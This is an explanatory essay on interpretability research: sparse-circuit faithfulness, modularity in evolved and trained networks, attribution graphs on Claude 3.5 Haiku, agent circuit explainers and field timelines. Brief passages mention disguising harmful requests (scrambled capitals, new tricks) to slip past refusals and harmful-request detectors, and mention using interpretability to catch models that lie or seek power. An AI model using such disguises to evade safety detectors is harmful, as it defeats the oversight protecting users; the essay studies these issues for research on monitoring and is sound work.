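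A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence that they understood a circuit is that they correctly predicted its mistakes. One model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compared the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The team therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did, even with all its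 parts in place. They also correctly predicted that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets.

The explanation predicted failures on unusual inputs, which is the kind of success that critics of interpretability could reasonably ask for. But Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

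### Circuits that are small, readable and wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits looked readable, and Drori then tested whether they matched what the models do.

One test used the search to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took around 10 parts. Choosing which parts to delete is therefore a kind of training, and with enough parts to choose from, a search can build a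 mechanism that the model never used.

Some parts also played a different role in the circuit than in the full model. One was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit. In another circuit, an attention head that had focused on the name in the full model attended equally to every word.

The most worrying test used sentences with two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on sentences with two men or two women, so it can't have relied on the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy on the mixed sentences. Many of those 77 circuits were nearly always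 wrong on the same-gender sentences because they used the second method.

Part of the explanation is that removing most of a transformer's parts puts it in an unnatural state. A transformer rescales its activations before the final step, which amplifies the few parts that remain. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. They became more faithful on the new sentences in one model but less faithful in another, so the scaling can't be the whole problem.

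As Drori says, his results count against the search for circuits, not against sparse training itself. He set deleted parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which he thinks may be more faithful. With averages, though, even choosing between "he" and "she" took around 100 parts. The bracket result is less vulnerable to this criticism than the figure of 16, because Gao and colleagues checked its prediction about long lists on the full model.

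Recent work also suggests that passing an ablation test is not enough to identify a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained ordinary and sparse models to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The circuits of an ordinary and a sparse model overlapped a lot when compared by their most important attention heads. But the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random, and it was sometimes close to chance when they compared groups of connections instead. They had more success with a more specific prediction. They identified parts that a sparse model used for proofs combining several rules but not for single-rule proofs, and removing these parts mainly damaged the combined proofs.

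### What repeated training can separate

Researchers can retrain a neural network as often as their budget allows and compare the results to see which features reappear, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution to do the same for a brain.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 small recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can remember earlier inputs. Each network learned one of four tasks: remembering signals, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing waves of a given frequency, or tracking a position from speed and direction. For each task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, then repeated this with harder tasks, larger networks and other changes.

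They compared the networks' behaviour by measuring how much their errors varied on unfamiliar inputs, such as trials twice as long as those in training. They also compared the networks' dynamics, meaning how activity changes from one moment to the next. Finally, they compared the connection weights after matching up the neurons as well as possible, since the order of neurons is arbitrary.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics and behaviour more alike but their weights less alike. In the memory task, for example, each input channel occasionally sends +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the last signal on each channel. With three channels there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to remember, so every successful network needs eight stable states of activity, but many different sets of weights can produce them.

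An explanation in terms of stable states could therefore apply to all 50 networks, even if a description of individual weights might apply to only one. In the fly model, versions with the same wiring and similar errors preferred different directions of motion. Training many versions helps with this problem because researchers can see which findings recur. A recurring finding may still come from the shared training method instead of the task, so researchers should vary the method too.

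The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Huang and colleagues found that the same changes had different effects when they compared the networks' patterns of activity with a measure that ignores how the patterns unfold over time. Larger networks were more alike in dynamics, behaviour and weights, provided that training changed their internal features equally strongly. This is encouraging, but the standard networks had only 128 units, and nobody knows whether the finding holds for large language models.

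### Whether a readable model explains the one in use

A company won't replace its best model with one that costs 100 times as much to run, so readable models are useful for safety mainly if they help us understand the ordinary models people use.

Deleting weights from an existing model may not make it readable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning image-recognition networks left their circuits with fewer weights but, on average, more units. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, also worked, but less strongly.

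These tests show that the ordinary model contains a signal that works like the one in the sparse model, but not that it computes the signal in the same way. The low overlap Sheng and Fu found between ordinary and sparse models doesn't settle this either, because they trained the models separately, and separately trained networks often differ anyway.

A better experiment would use ordinary models known to solve the same task in different ways. In the task with two people, for example, researchers could train some models to check the first person's gender and others to choose the opposite of the second person's. They would confirm the difference on sentences with two men or two women. Then they would train a bridged sparse partner for each model using only sentences with one man and one woman, where both methods give the same answer. Another team would examine only the sparse partners and predict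 how each ordinary model behaves on the sentences with two men or two women.

If the predictions were right for both kinds of model, researchers would learn about a particular model from its readable partner. If every partner showed the same mechanism, they would learn only how a network can solve the task.

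## Whether trained networks have modules as organisms do

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to analyse each of their simplest circuits, so nobody can cover a large model this way unless its parts can be understood separately. A system is modular if its parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. Organisms are quite modular. The forum post *Evolution of Modularity* gives the examples of protein subunits that still work when fused to other proteins and genes that biologists can manipulate to turn a fly's antennae into legs.

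In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, used the example of an insulated building to explain why modularity matters. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms differ for days. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough, because the rooms affect one another only through their overall temperatures. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. If a neural network were nearly decomposable, researchers could study one module in detail and summarise the rest in a few numbers.

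### How evolution can produce modules

Selection for performance doesn't seem to be enough to produce modules. Programs that imitate evolution usually produce tangled designs, according to *Evolution of Modularity*, so natural evolution must involve something that the programs lack.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when goals change but share sub-goals. A standard task in this research uses a simulated retina with eight pixels. In one environment, a network has to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right, and in another, whether there is an object on either side. Both goals require recognising the left object and the right object, and only the last step differs. Simulated networks evolved modules when the goal kept switching in this way, while those with a fixed goal evolved non-modular structures and adapted more slowly to new goals.

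In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. Real nerve fibres take material to build and energy to use, and they delay signals, especially when they are long. The researchers evolved populations of 1,000 networks on the retina task for 25,000 generations. In 50 trials, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, but this preference applied only a quarter of the time.

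They measured modularity with a score called Q:

Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected by chance

If a network has two equal modules and 90 per cent of its connections lie inside them, its modularity score Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because chance alone would put about half of the connections there. The typical network evolved with a penalty on connections scored 0.42, compared with 0.18 without one. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56 per cent of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without it.

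The networks evolved with a connection cost also performed slightly better. When Clune and colleagues switched the goal from "both sides" to "either side", these networks typically adapted in 3 generations instead of 65, though they had not been selected for adaptability. The team also searched for high-performing networks of every kind, and found both modular and tangled networks that performed perfectly. Selection for performance alone therefore doesn't favor modules, but adding a connection cost rules out tangled networks with high connection costs. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a connection cost also leads to modules arranged in a hierarchy.

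The evidence that changing goals produce modularity is more mixed. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that modularity did not increase in simulated gene networks with alternating targets, under any of the settings tested. Clune and colleagues also doubt that natural environments change in the right way often enough to explain most of the modularity in organisms.

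### What ordinary training leaves out

A language model is trained on a single goal, predicting the next token. But predicting one text takes grammar and arithmetic, while predicting the next takes grammar and an understanding of people's motives, so training contains something like changing goals with shared sub-goals. It is probably a weak version, because each training step averages over many texts. The network can therefore learn one tangled solution that works for all of them and never has to switch.

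Ordinary training does not penalise a network for having more connections. Engineers often penalise the sum of the squared weights, but this favours many weak connections over a few strong ones. One connection with a weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1. Ten connections with weights of 0.1, reading ten units that carry the same signal, have the same total effect but incur a penalty of only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

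The way weights change may matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a connection's strength by a random number with mutations that add one. Multiplying 0.01 by anything between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves it tiny, so weak connections tend to stay weak, and modules form if the goals are modular. Adding random numbers soon makes a weak connection strong again, and no modules form. Training also adds to weights, but the additions are calculated to reduce errors, so results about random mutations may not apply.

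### Why a brain's neurons may be easier to read

Biology may also make single neurons easier to interpret. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that single neurons tend towards single meanings because they can't fire at a negative rate and because both firing and wiring use energy and space.

Suppose two neurons have to represent two features, a and b, which vary independently between 0 and 1. The simplest code gives each feature its own neuron:

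neuron 1 = a, neuron 2 = b

Rotating this code by 45 degrees mixes the features:

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2, neuron 2 = (b − a)/√2

The rotated code contains the same information, and later neurons can recover a and b by adding and subtracting. If energy use is proportional to the square of activity, both codes use 0.67 units on average. In a network that allows negative activity, the readable code therefore has no advantage over the rotated one, or over the infinitely many codes rotated by other angles.

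But in the rotated code, neuron 2 is negative whenever a is larger than b, and can go as low as −0.71. To avoid this, a real neuron would have to add 0.71 to its activity at all times, which raises the code's average energy use from 0.67 to 1.17. The code with one feature per neuron needs no such addition, so it now clearly uses the least energy.

The argument depends on two conditions that the example meets. First, every combination of a and b occurs, so the combinations fill a square when plotted. Whittington and Dorrell note that separate neurons emerge only if the real combinations are close enough to a square. Second, there are as many neurons as features. When features outnumber neurons, as in superposition, some neurons have to respond to several features however the code is rotated.

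Standard language models are under little of this pressure. The activations that a transformer passes from layer to layer can be negative, and training doesn't usually penalize their size. The usual penalty on squared weights doesn't add this pressure either, because rotating the code leaves the penalty unchanged. The neurons within each layer are a partial exception, since each applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which ties the computation to individual neurons to some extent.

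Brains may therefore be easier to read neuron by neuron than standard networks. Whittington and Dorrell cite cells that track an animal's position as evidence of single neurons with clear meanings. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm the brain uses.

### What measurements of trained networks show

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether modules can exist without specialised neurons. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and focused on two that have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it indicates which of two stimuli is stronger. Two tasks count as modular if removing one part of the network's activity impairs only the first task and removing another part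 impairs only the second.

The team looked for such parts first among the neurons, then among directions found by rotating the activations, and finally among directions found by a more flexible linear map. They scored each division by how selective the damage was. Some networks used the softplus function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Where the team looked for modules | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
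|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions after a flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The first row fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument well, because only the networks without negative activity had modules made of neurons. This is not proof, because the two activation functions also differ in other ways. The other rows show that the tanh networks also kept the tasks partly separate, but along directions that can't be seen by examining neurons one at a time.

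Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. In those models they checked only whether sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning lay close together in the right set of directions, and they didn't remove anything. In all these tests they also had to know which two functions to separate, which a researcher looking for an unknown function would not know.

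Larger models seem to have some specialised neurons even without a rotation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's importance:

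importance = (activation on question 1 − activation on question 2) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

The researchers compared the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9 per cent on average, but by only 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. The effect was strongest for formal reasoning and weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 per cent within the domain and 2.0 per cent outside it.

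The models had no need to save energy, so saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, both while the model answers and while it learns. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

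These results are good evidence of specialisation but weaker evidence of near-decomposability. Even the 3.0 per cent overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of this size would share about 0.05 per cent of their neurons. The importance score is zero for any neuron whose activation is the same on both questions, like the quotation-mark detector in Gao and colleagues' circuit. If different domains share many essential neurons of this kind, the models are less modular than they look. Han and colleagues also did not measure how strongly the four groups of neurons affect one another, which Simon's definition depends on.

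The number of modules can also depend on the researcher. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), the user chooses how many groups to divide the neurons into. With 10 groups, one covers programming, but with 20, programming is split across several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both divisions may be useful, but neither shows how many modules the model has.

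### Models with built-in divisions

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers adopted this design mainly to save computation, so it gives these models a limited version of the energy budget that ordinary networks lack.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the experts in mixture-of-experts models are more interpretable than the undivided layers of ordinary models, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), more than half of the roughly one million sparse autoencoder features in every layer had a single dominant expert.

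An expert is not necessarily a module for a skill, however. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes conflicting findings about whether experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or respond mainly to particular tokens or to grammar. If a router always sends the same word to the same expert, a feature for that word will have a dominant expert even if the expert has no wider role. All the experts also read from and write to shared activations, so an expert in one layer can affect any expert in a later one.

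### How separate biological modules are

Biological modules are also imperfectly separated. One gene often affects many traits, as the omnigenic model predicts, and the neurons in the worm's head are heavily cross-connected. Saha and colleagues cite brain scans that showed no reliable separation between grammar and word meaning in the human language areas. But each point in such a scan averages over many neurons, so there could be a finer division that scanners can't detect.

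Biology may also look more modular than it is. Simon wondered whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it appears hierarchical because they miss the parts that are not. Biologists have made most progress where parts can be studied separately, and textbooks mostly cover those cases.

### Whether the difference will last

The lack of clear modules seems to reflect current training more than the nature of neural networks. Clune and colleagues got modules from the same kind of network by adding a penalty for connections, and whether Saha and colleagues' networks had specialised neurons depended on one function. Researchers can also add the missing pressures to language models. Weight-sparse training pushes a model to use fewer connections, and Han and colleagues cite work in which training a model's experts to specialise like brain networks made it easier to interpret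 and steer without harming its reasoning.

It is less clear what a capable model would lose by being modular. In the retina task, penalizing connections improved performance, but Gao and colleagues' sparse language models needed far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. Their method may be inefficient, or predicting text may require most parts of a model to interact.

To test whether training pressures produce modules, researchers could train models of equal ability, some with a penalty on connections, some with non-negative activity and a penalty on that activity, some divided into experts, and some with none of these. They could then apply Simon's criterion to each group of neurons that handles a task such as arithmetic. They would replace everything the group receives from the rest of the model with a few summary numbers, and check whether the group still behaves normally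 on new questions. If the models trained under a pressure passed and the ordinary ones failed, with similar amounts of computation, engineers could produce modules whenever they wanted them. If models passed only when they used hundreds of times more computation, under every pressure tried, interpretability researchers would have to plan for capable models that they can't study one part at a time.

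## Whether explanations can keep up with the size of models

If researchers can't study a model one module at a time, the amount of work depends on how many parts the model has and how many of them can affect one another. Researchers have extracted about 100,000 times as many features from one commercial language model as the worm has neurons. They also have less time than biologists, because newer models soon overtake the one they are studying.

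### How the number of connections grows

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders of several sizes on Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 30 million features. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that the interpretability company Goodfire used 589,824 features for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model.

| System | Parts | Possible pairs |
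|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 neurons | about 90,000 |
| Fruit fly | 100,000 to 200,000 neurons | 1 to 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| GPT-2 small | 589,824 features | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million features | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

Researchers chose how many features to use, so these numbers are not counts of everything the models represent. Haiku probably represents more than its 30 million features, since they left an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with about 11.5 per cent for 10 million features in a small research model with 18 layers. In July 2025 Olah and colleagues wrote that they were training transcoders with tens of millions of features but worried that they would eventually need billions.

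The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features form 10¹⁴ pairs, and a billion form 10¹⁸. A computer checking a million pairs per second would take about three years for ten million features and more than 30,000 years for a billion. Many of the connections it found would be interference weights, so the list would also be hard to read.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

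An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. It leaves out most pairs of features because few features are active at once. In Haiku's largest transcoder, an average of 235 features are active per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features. These form about 5.5 million pairs, compared with 9 × 10¹⁴ among all features.

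To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the prompt and replace its neurons with transcoder features. They keep the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each attention head reads from, fixed at their values from that run. They also add error terms for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, and each influence is again an activation times a virtual weight.

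Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5, and from a "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.25. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives influences of 2 and 0.5, so "Dallas" provides 80 per cent of the input.

An algorithm then removes the parts of the graph that contribute least to the output. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with related meanings.

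*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use a shortcut as well.

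The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. They also traced the same question about Oakland. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

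Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. When the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer. Reading a graph is much faster than the day Gao and colleagues needed for each simple circuit, but each graph covers only one prompt.

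Because the method holds attention fixed, its graph can't explain why a head read from one word instead of another. The error terms have no interpretation, and they can dominate the graph on unusual inputs. When Haiku received a request in scrambled capital letters to write password-stealing software, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the cause of the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a model may invent an answer because something switched off its "can't answer" feature.

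Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but can make it harder to generalise from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

### Improvements since March 2025

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain why attention heads read from particular words. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model had copied the earlier "Sally". The new method breaks down each head's attention into interactions between a feature at the current word and a feature at the word the head reads from. Some heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, and others, at the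 second "Aunt", attended to words with that mark. When the researchers removed the mark from those heads' input, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead.

The method also showed how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Attention heads attend to the answer where a "correct answer" feature is active, in this case 1945. The original graph did not include this step.

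The new graphs still don't automatically show why a head ignored the other words. They also use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the influences may be more specific to a single prompt. Some of the tools are now public on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. It lists transcoders for two small open models, and Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced circuit tracing with attention there in April. The figure of a quarter dates from before these improvements.

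### How quickly the specimens change

Biologists still study the species that Brenner chose in the 1960s, and Randi and colleagues could compare their measurements with a wiring diagram of it published decades earlier. Language models become outdated much sooner. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single measure of ability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). From February 2024 to mid-2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

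Seven weeks is a rough guide to how long researchers have to explain a model. They have longer if people keep using the model after it loses the lead, but they may also need to inspect new models that never take the lead.

The turnover would matter less if findings carried over from one model to the next. Findings about broad mechanisms seem to carry over fairly well. Researchers studying two-layer models first described the kind of copying in the "Aunt Sally" example, and Kamath and colleagues found a more elaborate version in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds numbers using rules of thumb such as "the answer is around 50", which an earlier study had also reported.

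The details carry over less well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists published circuits for the task with Mary and John. GPT-2 small's circuit has 18 attention heads in six groups, while that of the similarly small Pythia-160M has 14 heads in seven groups. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers grouped the heads.

Feature dictionaries may still work after a model is updated slightly. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, a 2024 post listed on GreaterWrong, covers the favourable case in which one model is a further-trained version of the other. For models trained from scratch, as for closed models, researchers can only use earlier findings to make guesses.

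### How much of the work AI systems can do

The main reply to worries about size is that AI systems can do the work of explaining. They already describe features in large numbers. The usual test of a description, which Heap and colleagues ran, is whether a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this test harder by including passages in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. The description "words about animals" might pass the usual test even if the feature responds only to dogs, but it would probably fail the harder one.

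A good score on such a test does not imply a low error rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the scores measure the quality of the explanation and can't distinguish genuine features from spurious ones. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks often score about as well as those of trained ones.

People also mislabel features. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that several labels they had based on examples of text were wrong. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Even if only 1 per cent of labels were wrong, a dictionary of 30 million features would contain 300,000 wrong labels.

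AI agents can also run experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 84 small transformers whose 163 relevant components had known roles. The agents were given the circuit, observed each component, proposed what it did and tested the proposal by intervening, with up to three attempts.

The best agent put 79 per cent of components in the right one of five categories, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 44 per cent of the time. Written descriptions of the components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The best agent at describing what the whole circuit does was right 83 per cent of the time. An agent with an independent 79 per cent chance of being right about each component would get every component of a ten-part circuit right only about 9 per cent of the time.

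The stronger agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but had trouble testing them. The agent using GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code worked. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks without a fixed procedure to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, and it intervened on the network in only 15 of them.

They also tried three agents on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, uses to add three numbers.

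| Model behind the agent | Whole circuits described correctly, small transformers | Components described correctly, Llama-3-8B | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the small transformers and worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it. One circuit isn't enough to establish a ranking, but the reversal suggests that error rates on test networks may not reliably predict error rates on real models.

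Measuring the error rate on real models is difficult. Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations with published human ones for six circuits. The agent looked competitive with the experts but didn't consistently match them. However, the model behind the agent seemed to have memorised at least one of the published results, and some of the human explanations were themselves doubtful. For example, researchers had described one attention head as reading from the previous token, but in a wider sample that token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

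Newer models may well make better agents. But the agents in these experiments started with a circuit that somebody had already found, so the results don't show whether agents can find circuits themselves.

### What would count as keeping up

A practical standard for keeping up is to explain a large share of a new model's behaviour, with a known error rate, before another model overtakes it. Researchers don't have to describe every feature to do this, and the critics' argument about compression suggests that such a description would be too long to use.

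Suppose researchers randomly select 1,000 of the prompts a model receives. At an hour and a half per graph, ten people working 40 hours a week could read all the graphs in about four weeks. Training the transcoder and testing the explanations would take extra time, but seven weeks might be enough. At the March 2025 success rate, however, about 750 of the prompts would remain unexplained, and hiring more people to read graphs would not help. For common behaviour, the quality of the methods therefore matters more than the number of people.

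Labour also limits the search for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including a case. A million prompts would include about ten cases, but reading their graphs would take 750 people a year. AI systems could do this much reading, but they would have to be very accurate. If they raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of the prompts, someone would have to find the ten real cases among about 10,000 false ones.

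By this standard, interpretability would be keeping up if the share of prompts it can explain rose well above a quarter as models grew, and if automated readers raised false alarms on fewer than about one prompt in 10,000 without missing the real cases. Researchers would have to measure both figures again within weeks of each new leading model's release. Interpretability would be falling behind if the share of prompts explained fell with each larger model, or if keeping it steady took a growing fraction of the cost of training, no matter how many features researchers had labelled.

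## What the timelines in biology predict for interpretability

Researchers can explain only some of what today's language models do, and they disagree about whether they will ever explain the rest. Biologists have had a similar wait. The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* appeared in 1986, and Randi and colleagues published their atlas of how its neurons affect one another 37 years later, in 2023. If interpretability took as long, counting from *Zoom In* in 2020, the wait would end in 2057. But the worm is only one case, and other biological discoveries took very different amounts of time.

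### From the genome to a sickle-cell treatment

Sickle-cell disease comes from one changed letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Biologists had identified the resulting fault in the protein by 1957, but they still didn't know how to correct it.

Doctors also knew that some patients have a milder disease because they keep making fetal haemoglobin, a form that most people stop making in infancy. In 2007 and 2008, geneticists scanned many people's genomes, much as they did for height, and linked higher levels of fetal haemoglobin to variants in a gene called BCL11A. In December 2008, Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and colleagues reported in *Science* that BCL11A suppresses fetal haemoglobin.

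Other cells need BCL11A, so switching it off throughout the body would be dangerous. In 2013 Orkin's group found a stretch of DNA that the gene needs to be active in developing red blood cells but not in certain white ones. Doctors can now take a patient's blood stem cells, cut the DNA there and return the cells, which then produce fetal haemoglobin. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the treatment, Casgevy, on 8 December 2023. In the trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

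The approval came 22 years after the first drafts of the genome and 15 years after the paper by Sankaran and colleagues. The researchers needed to understand one genetic switch well and could ignore most of the genome. They were also lucky that a few variants have large effects on fetal haemoglobin, whereas height depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects.

| Years since the start | Biology | Interpretability |
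|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worm's wiring diagram (1986); first drafts of the human genome (2001) | *Zoom In* (2020) |
| 2 to 4 | A genome-wide scan links a gene to a common cause of blindness (2005) | Superposition in toy networks (2022); features from a one-layer language model (2023) |
| 5 to 7 | BCL11A linked to fetal haemoglobin (2007 and 2008) | Negative results on sparse autoencoders (2025); global-workspace paper (2026) |
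| 12 | The stretch of DNA that controls BCL11A in red blood cells (2013) | |
| 22 | Casgevy (2023) | |
| 37 | Atlas of signals in the worm (2023) | |

The starting year for interpretability is debatable. Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) begins the field's history in 2014. Counting from that year would add six years to every figure in the last column.

### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

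The original circuits articles, all on image networks, appeared between March 2020 and April 2021, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the work that followed. Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, and in September 2022 they described superposition in toy networks. In October 2023 they used a sparse autoencoder to extract many readable features from a one-layer language model.

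Google DeepMind's interpretability team then spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would make any activation readable. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported the test in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that were not in the training examples. The team had expected a detector that used only a few features to ignore accidental patterns in those examples, and so to handle new tricks better.

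A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them and passed the ordinary test, but did clearly worse than a linear probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information, because a linear probe did worse on its copy of the activations than on the originals.

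The features did help the team find a flaw in their data. Harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and a detector could exploit this. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose such flaws too. Smith and colleagues said they changed course because several other groups had also got poor results, and that their result alone would not have persuaded them to.

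### The forecasts of 2025

A month later Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a much more hopeful forecast. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would produce such a scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also set Anthropic a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

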